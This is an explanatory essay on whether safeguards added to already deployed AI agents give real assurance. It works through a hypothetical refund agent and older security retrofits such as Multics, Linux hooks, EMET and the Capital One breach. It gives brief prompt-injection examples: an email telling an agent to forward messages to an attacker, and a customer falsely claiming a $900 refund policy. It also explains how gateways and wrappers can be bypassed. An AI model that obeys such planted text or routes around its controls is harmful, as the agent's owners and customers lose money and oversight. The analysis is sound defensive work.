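# Whether bolt-on controls give real assurance for already deployed AI agents

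## What are bolt-on controls, and what would count as assurance?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human intervention. Companies gave agents work such as answering customers and moving money before anyone had settled what should restrain them, and many are now adding safeguards to agents already in use. A bolt-on control is a safeguard added around a deployed agent without redesigning the agent. A built-in control is part of the agent's design, so the agent cannot work without it. A legacy agent is one that was in use before its present controls or rules existed. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Whether bolt-on controls can provide assurance depends a good deal on the claim.

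### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical example, a company deployed a refund agent in early 2025. The agent reads customer email, queries a customer database and issues refunds through a payment service. It makes 10,000 tool calls a day, which are requests to a program, database or service.

The language model at the centre of this agent only produces text. A surrounding program, usually called the harness or scaffolding, assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier steps, and sends it to the model. If the reply requests an action in the agreed format, such as a $40 refund on a certain order, the harness runs the matching tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

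Official and commercial descriptions differ mainly in how many parts of an agent they list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), lists at least one generative model and the scaffolding software that gives it tools. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), lists the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs, and calls each "a potential point of oversight". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, adds outside data sources and memory. Memory is text that the harness saves and puts into later prompts, so a false note about what a customer is owed can reappear weeks later.

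Credentials, the keys and tokens the agent uses to log in to other services, matter at least as much as any of these. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told NIST that agent frameworks commonly acquire broad credentials that last indefinitely and need no authorisation for each action. Anyone who takes over the agent can then use every account the agent can access. If the refund agent's payment key works for any customer and any amount, only other parts of the system limit refunds.

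An attacker can take over an agent without breaking into anything. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that orders the agent to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. A customer of the refund agent might write that company policy has changed and that the agent must now pay $900. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls systems based on language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use the agent's tools. In its view, no product or appliance fully removes the problem. The remainder is residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk*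 entry defines as the portion of risk remaining after security measures are in place.

### Where a control can attach

The refund agent's owner has since added a gateway, an injection filter, human approval for large refunds and a log. These controls attach at different places and serve different purposes.

The filter screens each email for planted instructions before the harness passes it to the model. A similar filter could screen the model's output. Such filters are usually classifiers, often language models themselves, so they are probabilistic controls, which means they sometimes make mistakes.

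The gateway receives the agent's tool calls, checks them against rules, and passes or refuses them. A rule such as "no refund above the price of the order" is a deterministic control because it always gives the same result for the same input. The gateway can also hold a large refund for human approval, which is a probabilistic control like the filter. The Australian guidance sensibly adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

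The owner's list includes no controls on identity or permissions, although the payment service could issue a key that expires within minutes and works only for small refunds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends fetching short-lived, narrow tokens at the time of the call and keeping secrets out of the text that the model processes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a control at the network level, blocking outbound connections to any destination not on an approved list. This stops stolen data from leaving by that route even after an attacker has control of the agent.

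The log does not prevent incidents by itself, but it lets people reconstruct what happened, provided the agent cannot edit it. *SoK* therefore calls for append-only logs on a separate machine. The survey usefully distinguishes what each control does: permissions and isolation limit the damage, human approval catches some of what gets past the other checks, and logs help people learn from incidents.

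One old script in the company still holds a direct key to the payment service. Refunds issued by the script bypass the filter, the gateway and the approver, and do not appear in the new log. Attackers also look for keys like this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) present *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which actions a control checks, and show how much this depends on where the control is placed. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. By their analysis, a simple gateway in front of remote tools checks one path for certain, while the harness's own permission system checks five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13,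 but it has access only to low-level events such as an opened file or a network connection. It could record that the old script had contacted the payment service without recording the amount. The gateway receives the whole request, including the amount, but only for calls that reach it.

These counts come mostly from reasoning about designs. The test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the one kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues ran missed eight of 15 actions. They count an action as "checked" if it crossed an enforcement point, whether or not the control then made the right decision.

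### Bolted on to what?

The harness's permission system is outside the model but inside the application, so a model developer would correctly call it external, and the company that wrote the harness would correctly call it built in. The label can also change without any change to the control. Suppose the refund agent's owner revokes every payment key except the gateway's. The agent then can't issue refunds without the gateway, so the gateway now meets the definition of a built-in control, even though it was added a year after the agent.

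Built-in controls do not necessarily provide assurance either. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that separates what the model proposes from what the host system authorises, with permissions and execution records as basic parts of the design. These controls are about as built-in as controls can be, but Jin states that the system provides no formal safety guarantees.

It is more useful to ask which part of the system a control can constrain without that part's cooperation. An instruction in the prompt never to refund more than the order's price works only as far as the model follows it. The gateway's rule does not need the model's compliance, but it does need every payment request to come through the gateway. A limit inside the payment service needs neither. (A reference monitor, the classic standard for such components, must always be invoked, resist tampering and be small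 enough to verify.)

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs in six regulated fields. Most of the requests were for data that the rules put off limits. Each scenario ran with no governance layer, with a layer that only recorded tool calls, and with a layer that blocked forbidden calls and stripped personal data from the results. The blocking layer reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

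The set-up made both results nearly inevitable. A blocked call returns no data, and the models had no sign of the blocking until the layer refused a call, by which time the attempt had already been counted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models can learn to respect a gateway, but it illustrates well how a gateway changes outcomes without changing the model's tendencies. Prompt wording did change those tendencies, shifting the share of runs free of forbidden attempts by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. An owner who sees leaks fall after installing a gateway should not conclude that the agent now behaves better. The attempts may well continue, and they would succeed on any route the gateway does not cover.

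### Three claims that sound alike

"We have a gateway on refunds" can be a claim that a control exists. A reviewer can settle that claim by checking a configuration file or the running system, without knowing how the agent behaves.

People often hear the same sentence as a claim that the control reduces risk. Supporting that claim requires comparing wrongful refunds before and after the control was added, or the results of test attacks with it switched on and off. Suppose 20 emails a day contain injected instructions and the filter catches 19. The filter greatly reduces risk, but one attack a day still reaches the model.

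In the strongest sense, assurance means that a stated harm cannot happen, or happens below a stated rate. Showing that "no refund above the order's price can leave the payment service" requires an argument that covers every route to that service. The old script's key provides a route around the gateway, so the argument fails however good the gateway is. Supporting a claim about a rate requires many trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that record at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. A day of 10,000 calls without a failure is therefore compatible with a rate of three bad calls a day. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble future use, which isn't true if an attacker keeps rewriting an email until it works.

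NIST's official definitions already make these distinctions. Its *security assessment* entry covers whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A purchase order and a configuration file are some evidence of correct implementation, but they show little about the outcome. One definition in NIST's *Security Assurance* entry is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim "has been or will be achieved". Another requires sufficient resistance to deliberate penetration or bypass, and the script's key would count against the owner there. Under these definitions, a system can be called "assured" only with respect to a stated claim.

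One way to write this down is an assurance case, which NIST's *assurance case* entry defines as an auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For the refund agent, one assumption would be "every refund passes through the gateway". A reviewer who reads that can look for other keys to the payment service, and would have a fair chance of finding the script.

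Owners do not yet have a NIST checklist made for agents. On 20 October 2026, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and the only outline available for download was for predictive AI. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in federal usage.

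### The case for adding controls, and the case against

Defenders of bolt-on controls point out that the agents are already in use. The refund agent's owner probably cannot retrain a model that a supplier built, and redesigning the agent takes time. While the agent continues to make 10,000 calls a day, a gateway can block bad refunds.

Many organisations that advised NIST also favour controls outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Two think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time, so relying on the model to refuse does not count as a control. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, which might be a reason to discount their support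 a little, but the NCSC has nothing to sell and also favours deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system can do. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. None of this is quite an argument for adding controls late, because a layer outside the model can be part of the design from the start.

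Critics think late controls give false comfort and delay the redesign. The legal blog Data Protection Report compares governance applied after development to a "Band-Aid", and reliance on after-the-fact controls to an aviation safety programme that consists mostly of investigating crashes. It calls for fixed code to determine in advance which tools and services an agent may call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also says that controls work best when designers include them from the start.

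The blog's model of good practice is the flight-control system that sits between the pilot and the aircraft and prevents unsafe manoeuvres. A gateway with fixed rules does much the same job, even if the owner installs it after the agent is deployed. The criticism therefore applies most to logs and anomaly detectors, and much less to a gateway that actually controls the agent's access to money.

The worry about delay is better supported. Lin (2022), in *Bolt-On vs Baked-In Cybersecurity*, explains that companies put off security because early work on it adds no features, and speed to market often decides which company wins. The cost of adding security later tends to grow with the number of users, and a late repair can force a company to revisit decisions from the start of the project. But Lin criticizes the alternative almost as strongly. Almost every vendor claims to build security in, but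 in practice designers often accept the required features as given and secure them as well as they can. Lin suggests asking a vendor for an example of a feature it gave up for security. A rebuilt refund agent that still reads strangers' email and issues refunds without approval would fail that test.

Lin's question also shows that the owner of a running system can remove permissions as well as add controls. The agent could draft refunds for a clerk to issue, or lose access to the payment service until a redesign is ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Revoking the old script's key would also remove a permission, and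 until someone does it, the gateway cannot support any claim about what the payment service will never pay.

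## What did earlier attempts to add security afterwards achieve?

Owners of older computer systems have faced much the same problem as the refund agent's owner, and several kept good records of what they added and how it turned out. The cases range from access rules for Pentagon mainframes in the 1970s to the security software that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. Some additions gave real but limited protection, and others caused damage themselves.

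### Multics

Multics was an operating system for large shared computers that MIT and its partners began designing in 1965. They expected users with conflicting interests to share one machine, so keeping users apart was a goal from the beginning. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run Multics in the Pentagon with Secret and Top Secret material on the same machine. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen the system's security, but Honeywell, the manufacturer, declined because it considered Multics secure enough. The Air Force then had two of its officers attack the system to show that it wasn't secure enough.

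Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, look back on that attack, which they carried out and described in a 1974 report. They bought ordinary computer time, practised on a duplicate machine elsewhere, and erased the traces of their break-in at MIT. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the protection, in the MIT system where developers worked on Multics, and Honeywell shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, and their report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error.

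The attack persuaded Honeywell to build the additions. *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by Van Vleck, one of the Multics designers, describes how they worked. Honeywell's developers attached a classification to every object on the computer and an authorisation to every user. A user with Secret authorisation could not read a Top Secret file, even if the file's owner had given permission. Someone working with Top Secret data could not write anything derived from it into a Secret file. Security engineers call such rules mandatory access control, because individual users cannot waive them.

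Karger and Schell give two reasons why the additions worked. Multics already had a structure designed for security, which the new checks could fit into. Honeywell also shipped the checks to every customer, because the Air Force had insisted on an ordinary commercial product, which would be cheaper and would benefit from normal maintenance. All data and all users were at the lowest level until a customer changed the settings. Anyone who wrote an application for Multics had to make it work with the new rules. Manufacturers of other operating systems sold similar enhancements as optional extras. These were awkward to fit to systems without the right structure, and many application developers did not know they existed.

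The enhanced system later underwent a government evaluation. Between February and July 1984, according to Van Vleck, the evaluators listed 106 ways the protection might fail, explored 84 of them and confirmed 70 flaws. Three quarters of the flaws were not exploitable, but five allowed an attacker to take over the whole machine. Olin Sibert, the team's Multics expert, had been confident that there would be no serious flaws, but he wrote a successful attack on the evening after the first planning session. Most of the flaws were simple programming errors, and none were in the design. Honeywell corrected all but the trivial ones. In 1985 Multics received a B2 rating, the third highest of seven levels.

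That rating supported a fairly narrow claim. Karger and Schell report that even the enhanced Multics was fit only for a relatively benign, closed setting like the Pentagon's, where everyone with access to the machines that handled classified data had a security clearance. For an open setting, where skilled attackers could plant malicious software, they thought it essential to restructure the system around a small, verifiable kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. They had already concluded in their 1974 report that patches and add-ons could not fix the fundamental weakness of operating systems at the time.

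Nobody finished that restructuring. In 1974 the most privileged part of Multics contained about 44,000 lines of code, much of which didn't need to be there. Prototypes suggested that its size could be halved, but they slowed the system noticeably, and the developers lacked the resources to fix that. The Air Force stopped funding the work in 1976. Bull, which had taken over the product, cancelled Multics in June 1986, the same month the government published its final evaluation.

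Schell had introduced the idea of the reference monitor and started the kernel project, so he was not a neutral judge of whether kernels were necessary. But the 1984 results give his view some support. Multics had a sound design and a decade of expert attention, yet there were still five ways to take over the machine.

### Access checks inside the Linux kernel

Linux inherited an older, looser set of rules from Unix. A file's owner decided who could use it, and an account called root could override everything. Around 2001, several groups were adding stricter controls, each with its own changes to the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wanted a single set of attachment points that any of these controls could use. This led to the Linux Security Modules framework, whose developers inserted hooks into the kernel's code. At each hook, the kernel calls a separate security module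 to check whether an operation may go ahead.

Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, count 216 hooks in an early version and explain why the developers put them so deep in the system. Programs send every request to the kernel through one interface, the system calls, so a check there would cover all requests, much as a gateway covers every tool call that an agent sends through it. But a program can ask for permission to use one file and swap in another before the kernel acts on the request. A hook next to the operation checks the object that the kernel is about to use. Because there is no single point inside the kernel where all these hooks could go, the developers had to find every place that needed one by hand.

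The same three researchers then looked for places the developers had missed. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger used a tool that examines source code without running it. They labelled each sensitive object, such as a file, "unchecked" when a function first obtained it, and marked the functions that operate on such objects as accepting only "checked" ones. The label changed only when the object passed a hook. The tool issued a warning if it found any route by which an unchecked object could reach a sensitive operation.

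The analysis issued 524 warnings for four parts of the kernel, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only counted how many programs were using an object or cleared its memory, and excluding these by hand reduced the total to 126. The remaining warnings included one error that the researchers proved an attacker could exploit.

The error was in file locking, which lets a program reserve a file so that others don't change it at the same time. A program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel used this number to find the file and called the hook to check whether the program could lock it. It then passed the number, instead of the file it had just checked, to the next function, which looked the number up again. Between the two lookups, a second part of the attacker's program could attach the number to a different file, which the kernel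 then locked without the hook's approval. Zhang and colleagues note that login programs try to lock a file that anyone can read, so an attacker could presumably use this flaw to obstruct logins. A refund gateway could have a similar flaw if it checked an order's price and the payment service then looked the order up again.

Linux without the hooks did not have this hole, because its own check came after the second lookup. The researchers sent a patch to the developers, who included it in later versions. An earlier tool by the same team had monitored the running kernel and found five anomalies, four of which were bugs that the developers fixed. Together, the two tools led to new or revised code at five hooks, about 2% of the total. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find so few exploitable errors, which suggests that the people who placed the hooks did it well.

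The method was incomplete too. It ignored objects stored in global variables, which made up less than 2% of the total, and was known to miss objects reached through other objects. It also showed that a program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading the file after the permissions changed, a gap the developers decided to document and leave open. So the claim that every access passes a hook was never quite true, but users of the framework could find out what the exceptions were.

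Jaeger and colleagues warned that ordinary changes to the kernel could leave hooks in the wrong place, and they wanted checks like theirs to become routine in development. Such trouble can last for years. Horn (2024) fixed another bug in the file-locking code 22 years after the first. If a program closed a file while the kernel was locking it, the kernel tried to remove the new lock. A security module could allow the lock but then block its removal. The kernel then used memory it had already released, which an attacker could probably exploit to read any of the kernel's memory. Only systems enforcing one of the added modules were vulnerable.

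I don't count this against the framework as a whole, which by then had supported several kinds of mandatory access control for two decades.

### EMET

Of all these cases, Microsoft's Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET) is probably the closest to a control that a company adds to an agent it did not build. EMET was a free add-on that made flaws in Windows programs harder to exploit. When a protected program started, EMET loaded its own code into the program's memory, where it could block common attack techniques, such as stitching together fragments of the program's existing code. Unlike the Multics and Linux developers, who could edit the system they were protecting, companies used EMET to protect programs that nobody was going to edit. They did not need the source code or the vendor's help.

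Microsoft's *EMET* (2016) explains why the company released the tool in 2009 and later retired it. New versions of Windows came out only every three or four years, and large customers often took years more to install them, so EMET served as a stopgap that could disrupt common attacks. Microsoft also used it to try out protections, many of which went into later versions of Windows.

By 2016, anyone could find ways online to bypass many of EMET's features, which blocked techniques attackers had used in the past but were not designed to last. EMET attached itself to low-level parts of Windows that were not meant to be used that way, which made some programs slower or less reliable. Any update to Windows or to an application could cause a new conflict. EMET had also not kept up with changes in Windows, and nobody had demonstrated that it worked against modern attacks. Microsoft recommended Windows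 10 instead and, after customers objected to the original end-of-support date, extended support by 18 months to July 2018.

Will Dormann of the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that studies software vulnerabilities, replied in *Windows 10 Cannot Protect Insecure Applications Like EMET Can* (2016). He pointed out that a protection in the operating system helps only the programs that use it. Control Flow Guard, one of the main replacements, worked only for programs whose developers had compiled them for it. Even Microsoft had not compiled all of Office 2010 to use an older protection that loads code at unpredictable addresses. EMET could impose protections on such programs from outside, so Dormann argued that an application was better protected on Windows 7 with EMET than on Windows 10 without it. He soon added a correction that a recent version of Windows 10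 let administrators impose some of these protections on individual programs by calculating a value for each one and entering it in the Windows registry.

Microsoft was right that EMET, the add-on, was brittle, but as Dormann correctly pointed out, EMET's replacement did not cover the programs that most needed help. Neither reported how many attacks EMET had stopped in use, so it is hard to say how much protection it gave.

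Microsoft in effect conceded Dormann's point a year later. It announced in *Moving Beyond EMET II* (2017) that Windows 10 would include EMET's protections for old applications, and acknowledged that many businesses depended on programs that might never be recompiled. Administrators could first run the protections in an audit mode to see what would break. Building the add-on into Windows seems a respectable outcome for a stopgap, but it took eight years, and administrators still had to turn on many of the protections program by program.

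The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, are sceptical of optional protections. A slide from one of their talks, *Optional Security is irrelevant (in the long term)*, argues that when software fails, people turn the protection off, and turn off more than they need to. It offers no data, though the history of Multics supports the same conclusion. Audit mode is a sensible response because it lets an administrator find conflicts between the protection and other software before users do.

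### Web application firewalls and the Capital One breach

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Companies often use one as a temporary patch. If someone discovers a flaw in an application, a new firewall rule can block the known way of exploiting it while developers work on the code. This can be very useful, since the repair may take weeks. But the flaw stays in the application until then, and the rule stops only the requests that match it.

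In the 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank, the intruder exploited the bank's firewall. The bank kept credit card applications on servers rented from Amazon. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), the FBI's account to the court, describes three commands. Because the firewall was misconfigured, the first command reached a server and obtained the credentials of the firewall's account, whose name ended in "WAF-Role". With those credentials, the second command listed more than 700 folders of the bank's data, and the third copied files from them.

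Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019*, an entry in the security company's incident database, explains how the first step worked. Amazon's servers can request credentials from an internal service. Outsiders cannot contact that service directly, but the firewall could, and the intruder made it relay the request. The firewall's account also had far more permission than inspecting web traffic normally requires, and could list and read private folders of credit card applications. The intruder took nearly 30 gigabytes of data.

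The bank's logs had recorded much of this. The intruder listed and copied data on 22 March 2019, and Martini reports that the firewall's account did not normally list folders. That was a fairly clear warning sign, but Capital One learned of the theft only on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on a public website. The stolen files included about 120,000 readable Social Security numbers and many more that the intruder could not read, because the bank had encrypted them or replaced them with substitute values. This protection was part of the data itself, so it still worked after the firewall failed.

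Other organisations had made this mistake too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), the intruder built tools to scan Amazon's customers for firewalls with the same kind of misconfiguration and took data from more than 30 organisations, including one that sold data and threat protection services. The indictment puts the number of Capital One applicants affected at about 100 million.

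After the Capital One hack, Amazon attributed the intrusion to the misconfiguration of its customer's firewall and "not the underlying infrastructure", in a statement quoted in Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019). This was accurate but incomplete. Wiz notes that Amazon later introduced a new version of the internal credential service, so part of the remedy was a change to the platform underneath the firewall.

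The refund agent's gateway could become a similar liability. The gateway is effective only if the owner revokes every other payment key, which makes its own key the one worth stealing. If that key can issue refunds of any size to anyone, an attacker who steals it doesn't need to go through the agent. The payment service should therefore also limit what the gateway can do.

### The CrowdStrike outage

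The largest failure of this kind came from CrowdStrike's security software, which customers add to their computers to detect intrusions, and involved no attacker. On Windows, part of the software runs inside the kernel, where it can observe almost everything and is hard for an attacker to disable, but where a fault can crash the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the data its software uses to recognise attacks. The update referred to 21 input values, but the installed software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and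 hospitals postponed treatment.

The software's wide coverage, normally an advantage, made this worse because every computer running it could receive the faulty update. CrowdStrike had not released the update to a small group of customers first, but it adopted staged releases afterwards. A company that puts a single gateway in front of all its agents takes a similar risk, although a failed gateway would usually stop the agents' work without crashing anything else. The company also has to decide what happens to tool calls while the gateway is down, because letting them through unchecked gives an attacker a reason to crash it.

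### What building security in would have cost

Failures like these make a redesign look attractive, and critics often compare bolt-on controls with a system that had security from the start. Lin argues that such a system has drawbacks too. Software is useful because of what it can do, and someone can abuse anything it can do. Locks and keys reduce the abuse, but a thief can steal a key. Past a certain point, a designer can make a product safer only by making it do less.

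Lin doubts that companies often make that choice, and says they treat security differently from money. No competent chief executive would insist on a feature regardless of its cost, and the finance director is expected to object if the cost is too high. Lin wants the head of security to have a similar role, while the chief executive still makes the final decision.

The Multics kernel project fits his argument well. A smaller kernel would have been easier to verify, but it made the system slower, and nobody funded a fix. EMET's users faced a smaller version of the same trade-off when a protection broke a program they needed. So a late addition should be compared with the redesign the owner would actually carry out, including the features the owner would give up.

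### What the successful additions had in common

The people who strengthened Multics and Linux could change the system itself, and they put the checks close to the operations they wanted to control. EMET worked from outside and became less effective whenever Windows or an application changed. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent to a kernel hook is a limit inside the payment service. Many companies will have to ask a supplier to add one, and I suspect their bargaining power will often matter more than their engineering.

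The better additions also reached everyone by default. Because every Multics customer had the new access rules, other developers had to write programs that worked with them, and the rules became a normal part of the system. A company that puts a gateway on one agent will probably have to make more and more exceptions as other teams connect tools that were never tested with it. If every new tool must work through the gateway before anyone can use it, its developers have to fix any incompatibilities themselves.

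People also kept looking for mistakes. The Multics evaluators found five ways to take over a system with an excellent reputation, and the Linux researchers found a hole that the hooks themselves had created. Both groups had the source code and could get their findings fixed. An agent's owner can do some of this by searching for payment keys outside the gateway, and searching again whenever a tool or the harness changes.

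The Capital One and CrowdStrike incidents suggest that the added component also needs limits of its own. It should have only the permissions its job requires, and its owner should try updates on a few machines before sending them to all. These limits are easy to neglect because people tend to think of a security product as reducing risk and forget that it is also more software with access to the system.

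Multics achieved the strongest result, but the government rated it only for particular protections, and the Pentagon used it for classified work only among people with clearances. That decision did not require believing that the system could withstand every attacker on an open network.

These conditions come from a handful of famous systems, which are not a fair sample. Most companies that add a firewall rule or an access check never publish the results. The conditions look plausible because each has a clear mechanism, but we can't use them to estimate how often retrofits succeed.

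### Where the comparison with agents is weak

A mandatory access rule on Multics could be exact because the system compared a file's label, such as Top Secret, with the user's authorisation. Some rules for agents are just as exact, such as a maximum refund. But whether a customer deserves a refund depends on what happened to the order, and a customer can lie about that. An agent that believes the lie may issue a refund that satisfies every rule in the gateway. The old access controls had a similar problem, since an authorised user could misuse a file, but the Pentagon could at least vet its users.

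The Linux researchers could also search for every route through the code, because a programmer had written those routes down. There is no comparable list of a language model's choices. The harness and the tools are still ordinary software, so their owner can check whether any of them can reach the payment service without going through the gateway. That check would find the old script's key, but it could not establish what the model will request next.

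The setting also differs. The enhanced Multics earned its good reputation among cleared users, and its evaluators warned against relying on it in an open environment. The refund agent reads email from anyone, so its everyday use is closer to the setting in which Karger and Schell thought additions would fail.

An agent's owner has some advantages over the people in these histories, though. The Linux developers had to find hundreds of places for their hooks, while a refund agent may have only a few tools and one payment service. Windows customers waited years for a new version, but a company can often change an agent's harness or revoke its keys in a day.

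## What can a control placed outside the agent guarantee?

A gateway can guarantee that certain things never happen, such as a refund above a fixed amount, if every refund passes through it and nobody can tamper with it. It can't guarantee compliance with a rule that no program could check from the requests it receives. Computer scientists worked out most of this long before AI agents existed, beginning with an Air Force study that Schell managed.

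### Three conditions from 1972

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's work on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed that a malicious user had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

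The panel applied these conditions to a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but GCOS suspended that check while it did work on the program's behalf, such as input and output, so the check was not always invoked. Counting GCOS as part of the monitor didn't help, because it contained at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

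The refund agent's gateway doesn't check every refund, because the old script can still pay refunds directly. Security engineers call the requirement that every action pass through the control "complete mediation". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises only that its gateway's rules apply to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". An owner can measure how much traffic that is. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper on an experimental operating system for agents, claimed that a gateway in the kernel covered all 123 paths from agent to system. A later count on the running system found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43, and the author withdrew the claim.

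Placing a control outside the agent makes tampering easier to prevent. If a gateway runs on its own machine and the agent can only send it requests, the agent can't edit the gateway's rules unless one of its tools or accounts gives it that power. A coding agent has that power if it can write to the repository where the company keeps those rules. A rule in the agent's prompt lacks this protection because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, untrusted text in the same prompt can override it.

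Whether a control is small enough to test thoroughly depends on what the owner counts as part of it. Comparing a refund with a limit takes a few lines of code, which anyone can test fully, but a commercial gateway also has to authenticate callers, interpret requests and look up facts. *Agenra* (2026) describes a checker whose core functions have mathematical proofs, but the checker cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and it can still get the wrong address from a compromised directory.

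Anderson thought there was little chance of making an existing system secure by retrofit. But the panel made an exception for systems whose users could submit queries but not write programs. Owners could secure such a system on existing machines if the query program checked every reference to the data, although they would still have to trust everyone who built it. A refund agent with three fixed tools is a lot like a query system. An agent that can run any command on a computer is much closer to the malicious programmer whom the panel thought add-ons could not stop.

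### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks for $40 back and the agent proposes a refund. The harness sends the gateway the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The gateway holds the call during the check, so no money has moved yet.

The gateway then identifies the caller, usually from a token that the harness attaches to the request. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user called John may process refunds, and only up to $500. The token shows only that the request came through John's login, so it is still valid if a planted instruction has misled his agent into requesting a refund he didn't want.

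Next the gateway evaluates the rule. Because the control is deterministic, it enforces the rule as written, including any mistakes. AWS's example contains a harmless one. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the printed rule allows only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. If the rule compares the refund with the price of the order, the gateway should fetch that price from the order database, because an agent under an attacker's influence could supply a false one.

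The gateway then allows the call, refuses it, or escalates it to a person. If no rule matches, the gateway applies its default, which for AWS's gateway is to refuse. After a refusal, the gateway has to tell the agent. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents their owners cannot modify, explains that the agent would otherwise continue as if the action had taken place. The refund agent might email the customer that the money was on its way.

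Finally, the gateway records the caller, the request, the rule it applied and its decision. This record can show that the gateway allowed a refund, but not that the customer received it, since the payment service may have rejected the card. The owner also needs the payment service's reply to confirm that the refund went through.

### Microsoft's ten-minute retrofit

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April as free software that works with the frameworks developers already use. It called the toolkit the first to address all ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit.

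Microsoft's *Guide* estimates that retrofitting governance onto an existing agent takes ten minutes. The developer installs the toolkit, adds about ten lines of code around the function that runs the agent, and writes the rules in a configuration file. The added code passes the user's text to the toolkit before the agent starts. If the text contains a forbidden string such as "DROP TABLE", a command that deletes a database table, the code stops without running the agent. Otherwise the original agent runs exactly as before.

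So the code in the tutorial checks the request to the agent but none of the tool calls the agent makes. If the refund agent's owner copied it, a customer who mentioned "DROP TABLE" while returning a database textbook would get no answer. An email asking the agent to empty the customer table would pass because it contains none of the forbidden strings. The code would not check the database command that followed, or any instruction hidden in a document the agent opened later.

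The configuration file also has gaps. It allows anything that no rule matches. According to its description, it blocks leaks of personal data, but the rule for US Social Security numbers only logs matches, and it searches incoming text rather than the agent's output, where a leak would appear. The closing demonstration submits three strings, blocks two and reports that governance is working. The sample agent has no tools and only returns a line of text, so the demonstration shows little more than that the string matching works.

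How well the wrapper is protected from the agent depends on the agent's tools. A model that can only call a few fixed tools can't edit the wrapper or its rules. But the wrapper, the harness and any keys they use are all in the same running Python program. If a tool lets the agent run Python code inside that program, the code could replace the check or use the payment key directly. *Agenra* has the same limit despite its proofs, because its boundary inside a Python program does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The tutorial also leaves the original function in place, so any other program in the company can call it.

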